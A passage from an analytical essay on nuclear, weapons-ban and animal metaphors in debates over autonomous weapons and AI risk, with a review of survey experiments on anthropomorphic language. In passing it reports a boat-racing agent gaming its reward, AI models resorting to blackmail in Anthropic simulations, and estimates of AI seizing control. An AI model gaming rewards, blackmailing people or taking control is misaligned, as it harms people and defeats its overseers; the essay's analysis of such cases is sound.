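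Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, made the best-known nuclear comparison when he opened a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024. "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation," he said, adding that the "preventative window" was closing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*. The conference summary, as reprinted in Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons*, repeated the Oppenheimer comparison and warned that geopolitical tensions could lead "a major scientific breakthrough down a very dangerous path".

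J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and after the war he called for international control of atomic energy. Schallenberg did not specify which moment of that career he meant. His remark about a window makes sense only if he meant the time before the first test in July 1945, which would imply that states can still prevent the weapons. But Oppenheimer is famous mainly for what he said about the test and its aftermath, when the bomb already existed and states could only exercise restraint.

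The physicist Leó Szilárd would fit the message better than Oppenheimer, because he tried to prevent a catastrophe before the bomb existed. He urged other physicists to keep their work on nuclear fission secret and warned politicians of the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, including a study by Katja Grace of Szilárd's efforts. Grace judged that he had, at best, limited or ambiguous success, which makes him a less encouraging precedent. Few listeners would have recognised his name either, whereas a film about Oppenheimer had filled cinemas the year before.

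### Grafting a new ban onto an old one

Campaigners who want to show that a ban is possible draw analogies with existing bans. Political scientists call it *grafting* when advocates attach a new norm to one that people already accept. Rosert and Sauer report that opponents of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, called them "de facto landmines". People who already condemned landmines only had to extend that judgement to another weapon.

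Opponents of landmines had earlier compared mines to weapons of mass destruction. They argued that both threaten masses of people, kill indiscriminately and tend to escape control, so states should give up both completely. This inference depended on the weapons harming people nobody had aimed at, which mines do. The comparison leaves out an obvious difference in scale, since a mine usually kills or maims one person at a time, but the inference didn't depend on scale.

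The Future of Life Institute ended its 2015 letter with several analogies to other weapons. It noted that chemists and biologists had supported agreements that "successfully prohibited" chemical and biological weapons, and that most physicists had supported treaties against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. Readers can infer from these examples that bans work. AI researchers can also infer that responsible scientists support a ban when others use their field for war.

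The second inference appeals to professional identity and could persuade an AI researcher who knows nothing about treaties. The first inference is weaker than the letter makes it sound. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years. Klyman and Piliero point out that the convention has no inspection agency, although they still consider it a possible model for AI. The convention did make germ weapons disreputable, which may be the most that a treaty on autonomous weapons could achieve against a state determined to cheat.

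### How campaigners stigmatised lasers and landmines

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with two that had succeeded. States adopted a CCW protocol against blinding laser weapons in 1995 and a separate convention against anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Both campaigns had simple messages: blinding is cruel, and mines maim civilians.

Laser weapons can silently damage the eyes of enemy soldiers from a great distance. Diplomats who first discussed such weapons in the 1970s grouped them with other "future weapons", and the subject seemed less pressing than napalm, which had already burned people. Advocates later treated lasers on their own. Although the weapon was still unfamiliar, people could imagine going blind and dreaded it.

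Supporters of a ban on blinding weapons had to answer the objection that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. They replied that the injury was sudden and permanent, that no prosthesis could relieve it, and that it could lead to depression and isolation. Some described the tissue damage in detail, including exploding eyeballs. They also argued that blinded veterans would need care and struggle to find work, which would burden the societies they returned to.

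The ICRC did little public campaigning on lasers. It held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and used the findings to persuade governments in private. The United States, which had opposed a ban, became a leading supporter. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind people permanently. Governments adopted the narrower ban, so armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident.

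Landmines were a harder case, because armies had used them for decades and considered them legal, defensive and indispensable. Three small organisations that had worked in war zones started the movement with public appeals and reports. Data from field hospitals showed how many people mines injured and where. Photographs connected the figures to people who had lost limbs, and a giant chair with a broken leg stood in front of the UN's Geneva headquarters. The campaign also cited studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of conflicts. If those studies were right, a government would give up little by signing a ban.

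According to Rosert and Sauer, campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims of mines "despite data to the contrary". This helped them portray mines as indiscriminate weapons. The convention has since led to the clearance of millions of mines, but the claim still misinformed people about who was dying.

### Why autonomy is harder to stigmatise

Unlike opponents of landmines, opponents of autonomous weapons have no single object to show, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a ship or a gun turret. It can also come in degrees, and an operator may be able to switch it on for one task and off for another. Rosert and Sauer cite the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for targets and crashes into them, as a weapon that already selects and attacks targets without human intervention. But an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely piloted one.

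Autonomous targeting leaves no characteristic injury. A surgeon who treats a missing foot may suspect a mine, but an explosive charge causes the same wound whether a pilot or a program aimed it. Campaigners therefore can't make their case with photographs of victims alone, as they did with mines. They first have to establish that no human chose the target, and armies have little reason to help them.

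Campaigners against autonomous weapons also have less existing law to build on. The landmine ban drew on the rule that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, and the laser ban drew on the rule against unnecessary suffering. An autonomous weapon does not necessarily break either rule. It might attack only warships in the open sea, or become better than a human pilot at telling civilians from fighters. It does lack meaningful human control, but in 2020, when Rosert and Sauer wrote, no binding rule of humanitarian law required such control, so campaigners were asking states to accept the principle and its application at the same time.

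Rosert and Sauer's explanation is plausible, but two successes and one unfinished campaign can't establish it. Without a comparison with failed campaigns, nobody can tell whether a familiar injury or visible victims make success more likely. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their study can't show how much each feature matters. Large numbers of visible victims can't be essential, because states banned blinding lasers before armies had introduced them widely. Landmines also seemed acceptable before anyone campaigned against them, so some of what now looks like a natural advantage was the result of the campaigners' work.

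In May 2020, 30 CCW parties supported a ban, but Rosert and Sauer could find no influential state willing to lead as Canada had on landmines. Support for new rules has since grown considerably, so the lack of a distinct object to ban has not kept states from taking an interest. The states' expert group has produced a provisional description of autonomous weapons based on function. Agreeing on a description is easier than enforcing a rule, because an inspector who examines a drone on the ground may not learn how its software will behave in the air.

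Events have also supported Rosert and Sauer's argument about procedure. States negotiated the landmine treaty outside the UN, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority and gave full voting rights only to states that supported a ban. The talks took 14 months. Rosert and Sauer wanted the campaign to press for majority voting in the CCW too, where Russia's objection was later enough to remove the word "negotiate". An advocate who cites the landmine ban as proof that states can act quickly should add that those states changed the voting rules first.

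### Extinction beside pandemics and nuclear war

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 lists the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". In a preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, the organisation said that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. It hoped that a short statement would overcome this and open up discussion.

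The CAIS statement on AI places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three risks. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that people may take this to mean that AI is just as important as the other two risks, that it is in roughly the same class, or only that governments should include it among the risks they work on. Someone can accept the last reading and reject the first, so the vagueness probably helped CAIS collect signatures from people who disagreed about how large the risk was.

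The headline of the Center for AI Safety's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* goes a little further. Both are stronger than the sentence people signed, which makes neither claim. The headlines also leave unclear whether AI is supposed to match nuclear war in the number of deaths it could cause or in how likely it is to cause them.

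In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, made the nuclear analogy more fully, saying that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. Countries have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but deterrence and luck may deserve some of the credit he gives to cooperation. If so, the record is weaker evidence of what cooperation could achieve with AI.

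Hendrycks also said that people should be having the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb was created. He identified the moment more precisely than Schallenberg did. But many of those conversations were about how to build a bomb before Germany could. Szilárd helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support the research. A laboratory could cite the same precedent to justify building advanced AI before its rivals do.

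Hendrycks argued that the public had ignored pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was likewise not too early to prepare for the risks of AI. He is right that public indifference doesn't mean a danger is small. But the public has also ignored many predicted dangers that never arrived, and people remember the ones that did. Epidemiologists who warned of a pandemic before 2020 could cite those of 1918, 1957 and 1968. There is no such record from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so anyone convinced by the comparison still needs an argument about how AI would cause a catastrophe.

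Some members of the public object to the comparison itself. Rethink Priorities had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. It then put the sentence to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. Among the 31% who disagreed this time:

- 36% said that other problems were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change
- 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction
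- 22% said that AI was not a threat yet
- 3% dismissed the fear as science fiction

One respondent found it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war". Another wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities concludes that comparisons with other major threats might provoke a backlash, and that some people who object to them might still support action on AI. Its survey can't show that the comparison put anyone off, because all respondents read the same sentence, which included it. Those who complained about the comparison may have disagreed for other reasons and mentioned it because it was the easiest objection to make.

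Agreement with identical wording also varies from poll to poll. The 70% agreement in the 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite is 11 points higher than Rethink Priorities' first figure. The polls used different samples and may have offered different answer options. To measure how the comparison affects agreement, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read the sentence with or without its last ten words, from "alongside" to "war". With 2,000 people in each group and agreement near 60%, they could estimate the effect to within about 3 percentage points. They should also ask how people understood "alongside", since the comparison could raise agreement by making readers think the risks are equal, which is not stated in the sentence.

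### An atomic agency or a Manhattan Project

Nuclear history is also a source of designs for AI institutions. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Guterres suggested something similar. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Altman has also suggested a national regulator like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power stations. Others want a government-led programme to build advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs.

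Proposals modelled on nuclear history lead to very different policies. An IAEA for AI would restrain every country, while a Manhattan Project for AI would help one country get ahead. People who fear losing control of AI may find a reactor regulator, which deals with accidents that nobody wants, a better model than an agency designed to catch governments secretly making bombs. Saying that AI is like nuclear technology therefore doesn't support any particular policy until the speaker specifies which part of nuclear history is supposed to repeat itself.

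Hatz reports an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord against at least one version of a Manhattan Project for AI. Ord found that Soviet spies had obtained key ideas from Los Alamos despite its security. He argued that rivals would also stay close behind a secret AI project, so its scientists would have little time for safety work at the end and would need to do it from the start. This assumes that AI secrets are at least as easy to steal as atomic ones, which seems likely, since a thief can carry away a trained model as a computer file.

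The Baruch Plan, the best-known attempt at international control, also failed. The United States presented it to the UN in 1946, proposing that an international organisation control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They add that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

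### Objections to the nuclear model, and replies

Critics of an IAEA for AI complain most often about verification. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, and states find it hard to move reactors and centrifuges unnoticed. AI models are software, which changes quickly and leaves much less to measure. Supporters of such an agency reply that inspectors could monitor the hardware instead. Training an advanced model requires many specialised chips, which few companies can make. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, studied past nuclear inspections and concluded that checks on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early.

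The nuclear analogy holds in part, because inspectors could monitor chips to learn who is training a large model, much as they monitor enrichment to learn who could make a bomb. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a finished model that anyone can download. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the possible consequences of AI and nuclear technology, not their physics, and describes the speed at which AI spreads as the key difference. Chip controls have to work before training ends, because afterwards they can do little more than limit how many copies of the model run.

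Klyman and Piliero's second objection concerns dual use. Nuclear technology and AI both have peaceful and violent uses, but they argue that nuclear inspectors can check for a clear threshold, because a power station doesn't need bomb-grade uranium. An AI model that helps a chemist design a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They recommend rules for behaviour instead, and cite the American and Chinese presidents' 2015 promise not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property. The promise isn't evidence that either country kept it, so this precedent needs testing as much as the IAEA does.

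The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is also less sharp than they suggest. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or, if they run for longer, for a bomb, which is why governments have argued for years over Iran's. The IAEA has dealt with a dual-use technology from the start. Nuclear technology and AI therefore differ in degree, but the difference may be large enough to matter, because inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium and have no equivalent measurement for the danger of an AI model.

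The third objection is that experts still disagree about whether and how AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas after Hiroshima everyone could see what an atomic bomb did. Several researchers in Hatz's review see this lack of consensus as an obstacle to any agency. Defenders of the analogy can reply that the better comparison is with the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first test in 1945, when scientists had to act on a danger that was still theoretical and those who waited for a demonstration acted too late.

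The reply that nuclear fission was also once a theoretical danger answers anyone who says governments should ignore a danger until it has killed people, but it is less useful as evidence that the danger from AI is real. By 1939 physicists had measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, and could begin to calculate whether a chain reaction would sustain itself. Nobody has a comparable calculation for an AI system escaping control. Fission is also a convenient example, because it is a theoretical danger that turned out to be real.

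Hatz defends the comparison despite these differences. In her view, researchers often use it in ways that don't require a close match: to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what to avoid, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since statesmen once seriously considered giving up control of nuclear technology. She is right that a comparison can be instructive even where it fails. For example, researchers can learn about software by working out why the IAEA's methods would not suit it.

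A warning from history also depends on similarities between the two cases. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a lesson for AI only if today's rivals would distrust an offer from the leader in AI for similar reasons. The analogy with nuclear deterrence has the same limitation. Hendrycks and two co-authors adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which a state refrains from seeking dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI projects. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it would have to notice a dangerous AI project in time to stop it, which again raises the problem of verification.

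Other critics reject comparisons altogether. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and too poorly understood for analogies to support confident predictions. If so, comparisons with harmless technologies are no more reliable than comparisons with nuclear weapons. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records one speaker arguing that AI is not analogous to nuclear weapons and that measured optimism is therefore justified. The failure of the analogy removes one reason for fatalism, but it doesn't justify optimism, because AI could be dangerous in a way that no weapon has been.

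### Shared vocabulary

Advocates in the two debates now use each other's language as well as each other's precedents. On 12 November 2026, four days before the Geneva conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) issued a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots. In it, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to address "the existential dangers posed by autonomous weapons systems", and Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International warned of "devastating consequences for humanity".

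In the debate about AI catastrophe, an existential danger is usually one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The joint statement lists unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability, which are serious harms, but none of them would end humanity. In everyday English, "existential" can also describe a threat to the survival of a community or a principle, and Coyle may have meant that. Readers who know the word from warnings about superintelligence may think she is claiming much more. She gains some of the urgency of those warnings, but a sceptical diplomat may ask her to show how a drone could cause extinction.

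Advocates of controls on military AI in general make a similar connection through nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes nuclear arms control as its main framework, partly because it dealt with "existential-level risks" that the paper considers comparable to those from advances in military AI. The paper acknowledges that no historical analogy fits perfectly. It sets aside alternatives such as chemical weapons treaties because using several frameworks would fragment its argument, and adds that people in AI already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Those intuitions make the comparison quick to explain without making it more accurate, and readers who already think in terms of deterrence may be slow to notice that missiles are much easier to count than targeting software.

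## Metaphors that give machines a mind

Metaphors are harder to check than explicit analogies with nuclear weapons or landmines, because listeners fill in most of the comparison themselves. If an official calls an AI model a tool, listeners will assume that it has an owner, does nothing until somebody uses it and can't be at fault for an injury. Calling it a creature will lead them to assume that it has aims of its own and may resist its keepers.

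In both debates, the most important assumptions are about whether people can stop the machine and who should be held responsible for the harm it does.

### Demons, tiger cubs and creatures

Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called AI probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" while taking audience questions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, quotes the line that made the remarks famous, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." Musk reminded the audience of stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but cannot.

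Musk's comparison of AI to a summoned demon implies that AI is inherently malicious, which the argument for AI catastrophe doesn't require. It also implies that precautions are useless, since the holy water in his story fails to control the demon. Yet Musk asked for an international framework to oversee AI, which makes sense only if some precautions work, and he helped found OpenAI in December 2015. The metaphor is clearer about blame, which it places on the man who summons the demon.

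Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, compares AI to a tiger cub. In April 2025 he told CBS News that "the best way to understand it emotionally" was to think of somebody with a really cute cub, who should worry unless he knows it won't turn on him later. A cub has no malice and can't yet do much damage, so the metaphor works as a reply to people who point out that today's chatbots seem harmless. It also implies that the owner bears a heavy responsibility. In English and American law, someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes even if he was careful.

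In an interview covered by Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub. People know what a cub will become because others have raised tigers, but nobody has seen what a much more advanced AI system would be like, and critics dispute that it would resemble a tiger at all. In the same interview, Hinton gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems will take control from humans, and called this a "wild guess". The guess is more informative than the metaphor, because listeners can't tell from the metaphor whether he thinks an attack is likely or merely possible.

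Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the idea much further in an October 2025 speech, which he published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* and which later caused a political row. He recalled that as a child he saw frightening shapes in his bedroom, turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people who turn on the light find "true creatures". He said they are dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and must acknowledge it, make peace with it and tame it.

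The bedroom story also affects how the audience sees anyone who disagrees. It casts people who call AI a tool as children who want to go back to sleep, or as companies that spend "tremendous amounts of money" to keep the light off. Clark adds that anyone who doesn't believe in the creature is "guaranteed to lose". None of this shows whether the sceptics are right. His contrast between tools and creatures also leaves out machines that are complicated and unpredictable without being creatures. In May 2010, for example, automated trading programs helped drive American share prices sharply down and back up in about half an hour.

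Clark's best example fits a badly designed machine at least as well as a creature. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, wrote about a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. It never finished the race. It steered in circles, hit walls and caught fire, because this let it keep running over a barrel that earned points. Its designers had rewarded points when they wanted it to finish the race. Listeners can understand the worry about badly specified goals from this story, and see that the designers made the mistake, without supposing that the boat was alive.

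After the speech, the audience discussed whether Clark's argument depended on AI systems being sentient. He answered that it did not. He is frightened by behaviour that nobody can fully explain or predict, whether it comes from self-awareness or from imitating a person. This is reasonable, but one passage of the speech seems to rely on self-awareness. Clark says a system now starting to design its successor is "increasingly self-aware" and "therefore" will surely come to think about how it wants to be designed. A few lines later he says only that he can't rule this out.

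### Grown, not built

Clark also calls AI "more akin to something grown than something made". Yudkowsky and Soares similarly title the second chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted". In the online *Resources for Chapter 2*, they argue that AI is not "just another tool" because it differs from traditional handcrafted software.

This metaphor has a clear technical basis. A programmer who writes payroll software chooses each instruction, and can usually find the line that caused a mistake. Engineers who make a language model choose a structure, a large collection of text and a measure of error. A computer then adjusts billions of numbers in small steps that reduce the error, a procedure called gradient descent. Nobody picks the final numbers, and researchers can explain only some of what those numbers do.

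"Grown" also suggests, less accurately, that developers have little influence over the result. An acorn will become an oak however the gardener treats it, whereas developers choose what data a model learns from, which behaviour to reward, when to stop training and whether to release the model. Yudkowsky and Soares use the metaphor to argue that developers lack control, which makes those who carry on more blameworthy. But a company could use it as an excuse after an accident, because "the model grew a bad habit" sounds more forgivable than "we trained it badly".

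### Parrots, tools and normal technology

People who reject the image of AI as a creature have their own metaphors. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper. They meant that a language model strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. The choice of animal is odd, since parrots have minds and want things. The phrase implies that a chatbot's threat or promise is no evidence of an intention, and that the company is responsible for what its chatbot says. Some listeners will also infer that the models are harmless. Bender and her co-authors didn't claim that, and their paper was about the dangers of such models. A program that understands nothing can still delete files if someone lets it run commands.

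The word "tool" implies that the user is in charge. This suits companies that want customers to feel confident, and it also helps them when something goes wrong, because people usually blame the user rather than the tool. The metaphor fits a spell checker better than it fits software agents that carry out long tasks without supervision. Clark mocks it by imagining a hammer that comes off the production line and remarks how interesting it is to be a hammer. A critic could reply that a program trained on human writing produces sentences about itself the same way it produces sentences about anything else.

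Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, proposed in 2025 that people should see AI as "normal technology". They mean that its effects will spread slowly and that people can remain in control. The effects could still be large, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. The phrase is more a frame than a metaphor. It directs attention to regulation, adoption and ordinary accidents, and away from systems that might act against their owners. "Normal" is also a reassuring word, which makes emergency legislation less appealing.

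For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, to look for patterns in this kind of language. They describe three debates, about how developers make AI, what sort of mind it has, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. "Grown" belongs to the first debate, while "tool" and "creature" belong to the second, in which people's views range from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind".

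Deciding whether AI has a mind doesn't settle how fast to develop it. Many people regard guns as tools and still want strict limits on them, and someone could believe that AI systems have minds and welcome more of them.

### The metaphors people choose themselves

Advocates' metaphors compete with those that people already have. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They collected 11,790 valid answers in 12 separate months between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted most of them into 20 types. Tools and brains were the most common, at about 10% each, followed by search engines at 9% and assistants and robots at 8% each. Gods accounted for about 1%, as did folklore figures ranging from fairy godmothers to Satan. Another 2% chose animals, including one respondent who anticipated Hinton by comparing AI to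 a tame wolf, which is "really cool but has potential to be dangerous".

The researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each answer better than "it". On this measure, human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period. A score for warmth, based on how close the wording was to words such as "friendly", rose by 41%, while a similar score for competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. If advocates convince people that AI has a mind, those people may therefore imagine that mind as friendly.

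People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. The type of metaphor explained 3% of the variation in trust beyond what demographics, the date and how much people used AI explained. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the metaphors caused the trust, and someone may well call AI a thief because they already distrust it. Participants also gave their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, so having just written "thief" may have affected some answers.

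### Whether a weapon decides

The most important figure of speech in the campaign against autonomous weapons is the verb "decide", as in Jody Williams's objection to letting machines make life-or-death decisions. Campaigners seldom describe the weapons as demons.

An autonomous weapon compares data from its sensors with a stored description of a target, and fires if the match is close enough. Engineers call this a decision, in the same sense that a thermostat decides to turn on the heating. Campaigners who say that a machine decides to kill mean that no human chose this victim. They don't usually mean that the machine deliberates, since part of their objection is that it can't. "The machine decided" briefly expresses their worry about the lack of human choice, which might be obscured by an account of sensors and thresholds.

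Saying that a machine "decided" to kill leaves out the commander who chose the weapon, the place and the time, and can make her seem like a bystander. This should trouble campaigners who warn that nobody will answer for such killings, because a defence lawyer could use the same wording. Anthis and colleagues cite a proposal by Johnson and Verdicchio to count the people involved as part of an "AI system", because debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the humans behind the harm.

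Language is *anthropomorphic* when it attributes human capabilities or characteristics to something that isn't human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found two common ways of writing about AI like this. A writer can use a verb that people associate with humans, such as "think", or can present the system as the actor rather than as a tool that somebody uses.

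"The weapon decides whom to kill" gives the weapon a mind and leaves out the commander. The US Defense Department's definition, in which weapons "select and engage targets", uses drier verbs but still makes the weapon the actor, so it leaves out the commander just as thoroughly as the campaign's language does. An alternative that avoids both problems is "The commander used the weapon to attack whoever matched a stored profile, without knowing who that would be." This is too long for a slogan, but it expresses the moral worry and identifies the commander as the one acting.

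### Testing metaphors about crime

Psychologists disagree about whether a single metaphor can change anyone's view of a policy. In a well-known 2011 study, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report that described crime in an invented city as either a beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of this research, people who read about a virus were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment.

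Gerard Steen and two colleagues repeated the test in 2014 with some additions, including a version of the report that had no metaphor. In four experiments they found no difference between the effects of the beast and virus metaphors. Reading about crime made people more supportive of enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied with new data in which the metaphor did have an effect. If the effect exists, it is probably small and depends on the details of the text and the questions.

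### Plain and anthropomorphic texts about AI

Hou and colleagues ran a similar test with everyday language about AI. Between January and May 2026 they collected 900 responses from people in the United States who had no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles and then answered more questions. The researchers excluded those who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815.

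Four groups, each of 162 to 191 people, read neutral articles explaining either large language models or the systems that recommend films and products. The articles on each topic came in an anthropomorphic and a plain version with the same content. For example, the anthropomorphic version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version had "the mechanisms behind them".

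A fifth group, of 97 people, read the "Doomsday" texts, which were unedited extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about Hinton's warnings and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

The researchers analysed the answers with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here the hypotheses were that the text had an effect and that it had none. A factor of 7 for no effect means the results were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. Hou and colleagues treated factors below 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence. Factors in the table are for no effect unless marked otherwise. The first three columns compare anthropomorphic with plain texts, and the last compares answers before and after the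 Doomsday texts.

| Question | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both combined | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | 2.64 | 1.55 | 6.67 | 4.83 |
| Developer's responsibility | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| AI system's responsibility | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 | 2.21 |
| Humans losing control | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 | 1.47 |
| AI as good as doctors | 2.05 | 2.19 | 4.93 | 2.25 |
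| Preferring AI to doctors | 6.72 | 3.09 | 6.19 | 1.25 |
| AI as good as teachers | 1.60 for an effect | 3.76 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| Preferring AI to teachers | 3.68 | 5.99 | 5.87 | 1.41 |
| AI replacing experts | 4.35 | 2.87 | 4.90 | 2.60 for an effect |
| AI replacing human interaction | 2.44 | 3.63 | 3.82 | 1.94 |
| The six replacement questions together | 3.28 | 8.76 | 9.17 | 7.01 |
| Whether safety testing works | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 | 36.87 for an effect |
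| AI's overall impact on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 | 147,324 for an effect |

With the results for both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures gave moderate evidence that anthropomorphic wording made no difference, and the other was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues found no sign that people who read about a model that "thinks" will hold it responsible instead of the company, as critics worry. In every group, participants on average ranked the user as most responsible and the AI system as least.

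These factors depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. For questions with five-point scales, they assumed a typical effect of about half a point, which is quite large for changing a few verbs. When they halved the expected effects, the number of measures with moderate evidence for no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems, though they describe the results as generally consistent. No measure gave moderate evidence of an effect either. The experiment suggests that large effects are unlikely but is much less informative about small ones.

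The Doomsday texts clearly changed participants' answers to two questions. Their rating of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and they became less confident in safety testing. In the other groups, the impact rating rose slightly. The evidence favoured no change on three other measures and was inconclusive on eight, including the one on losing control.

That last result is probably misleading. Agreement that humans might lose control fell in all five groups because Hou and colleagues used more extreme statements after the reading than before it, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI systems off. Agreement fell by only 0.14 points among people who had read the Doomsday texts, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other groups. The warnings therefore probably made people more worried about control than the neutral articles did, although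 the researchers didn't test this difference.

Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, before and after reading, and had a language model count the anthropomorphic phrases. The number rose after the Doomsday texts. They call the evidence for this increase strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own standard. Participants also saw a different picture after reading, which could account for some of the increase.

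Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's substance may matter more than its style, much as Steen found with crime. The Doomsday texts don't quite establish this, because they differed from the neutral articles in several ways. They quoted a famous scientist, described a blackmail attempt and were full of anthropomorphic language, and nobody read a plain version of them for comparison. An anthropomorphic verb might slightly strengthen an alarming text, as the film pictures seemed to in the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues. The neutral articles also contained nothing as vivid as a demon or a tiger cub.

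The researchers give further reasons for caution. Their sample may have been too small to detect a slight effect, which could still matter if it reached millions of people. Participants were all Americans on a survey website and read the texts only once, whereas the public has heard for years that chatbots think, know and want things. Cheng and colleagues recorded growth in human-like metaphors over more than a year. If journalists' and companies' language contributed to that growth, an experiment averaging 38 minutes would probably miss the effect.

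## Race metaphors and stereotypes of the enemy

The "AI race" metaphor describes the makers of AI, unlike demons, parrots and tools, which are metaphors for the machine itself. People who speak of a race usually have a particular rival in mind, and they often stereotype that rival, because losing matters much more if the winner is a villain.

### What makes a race

Calling AI development a race implies that the countries involved are heading for the same finish line, that one of them will win, and that any country that slows down gives the others an advantage. Listeners who accept a politician's claim that two countries are racing to build AI may accept all of these assumptions, even though the politician hasn't argued for them.

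Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will become "ruler of the world". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects recent American examples. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and compared the contest to the race to the Moon. Vice President JD Vance warned that if Americans paused for safety, they might be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment between a system's goals and human ones. Democrats use the same logic. Senator Chuck Schumer said that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere.

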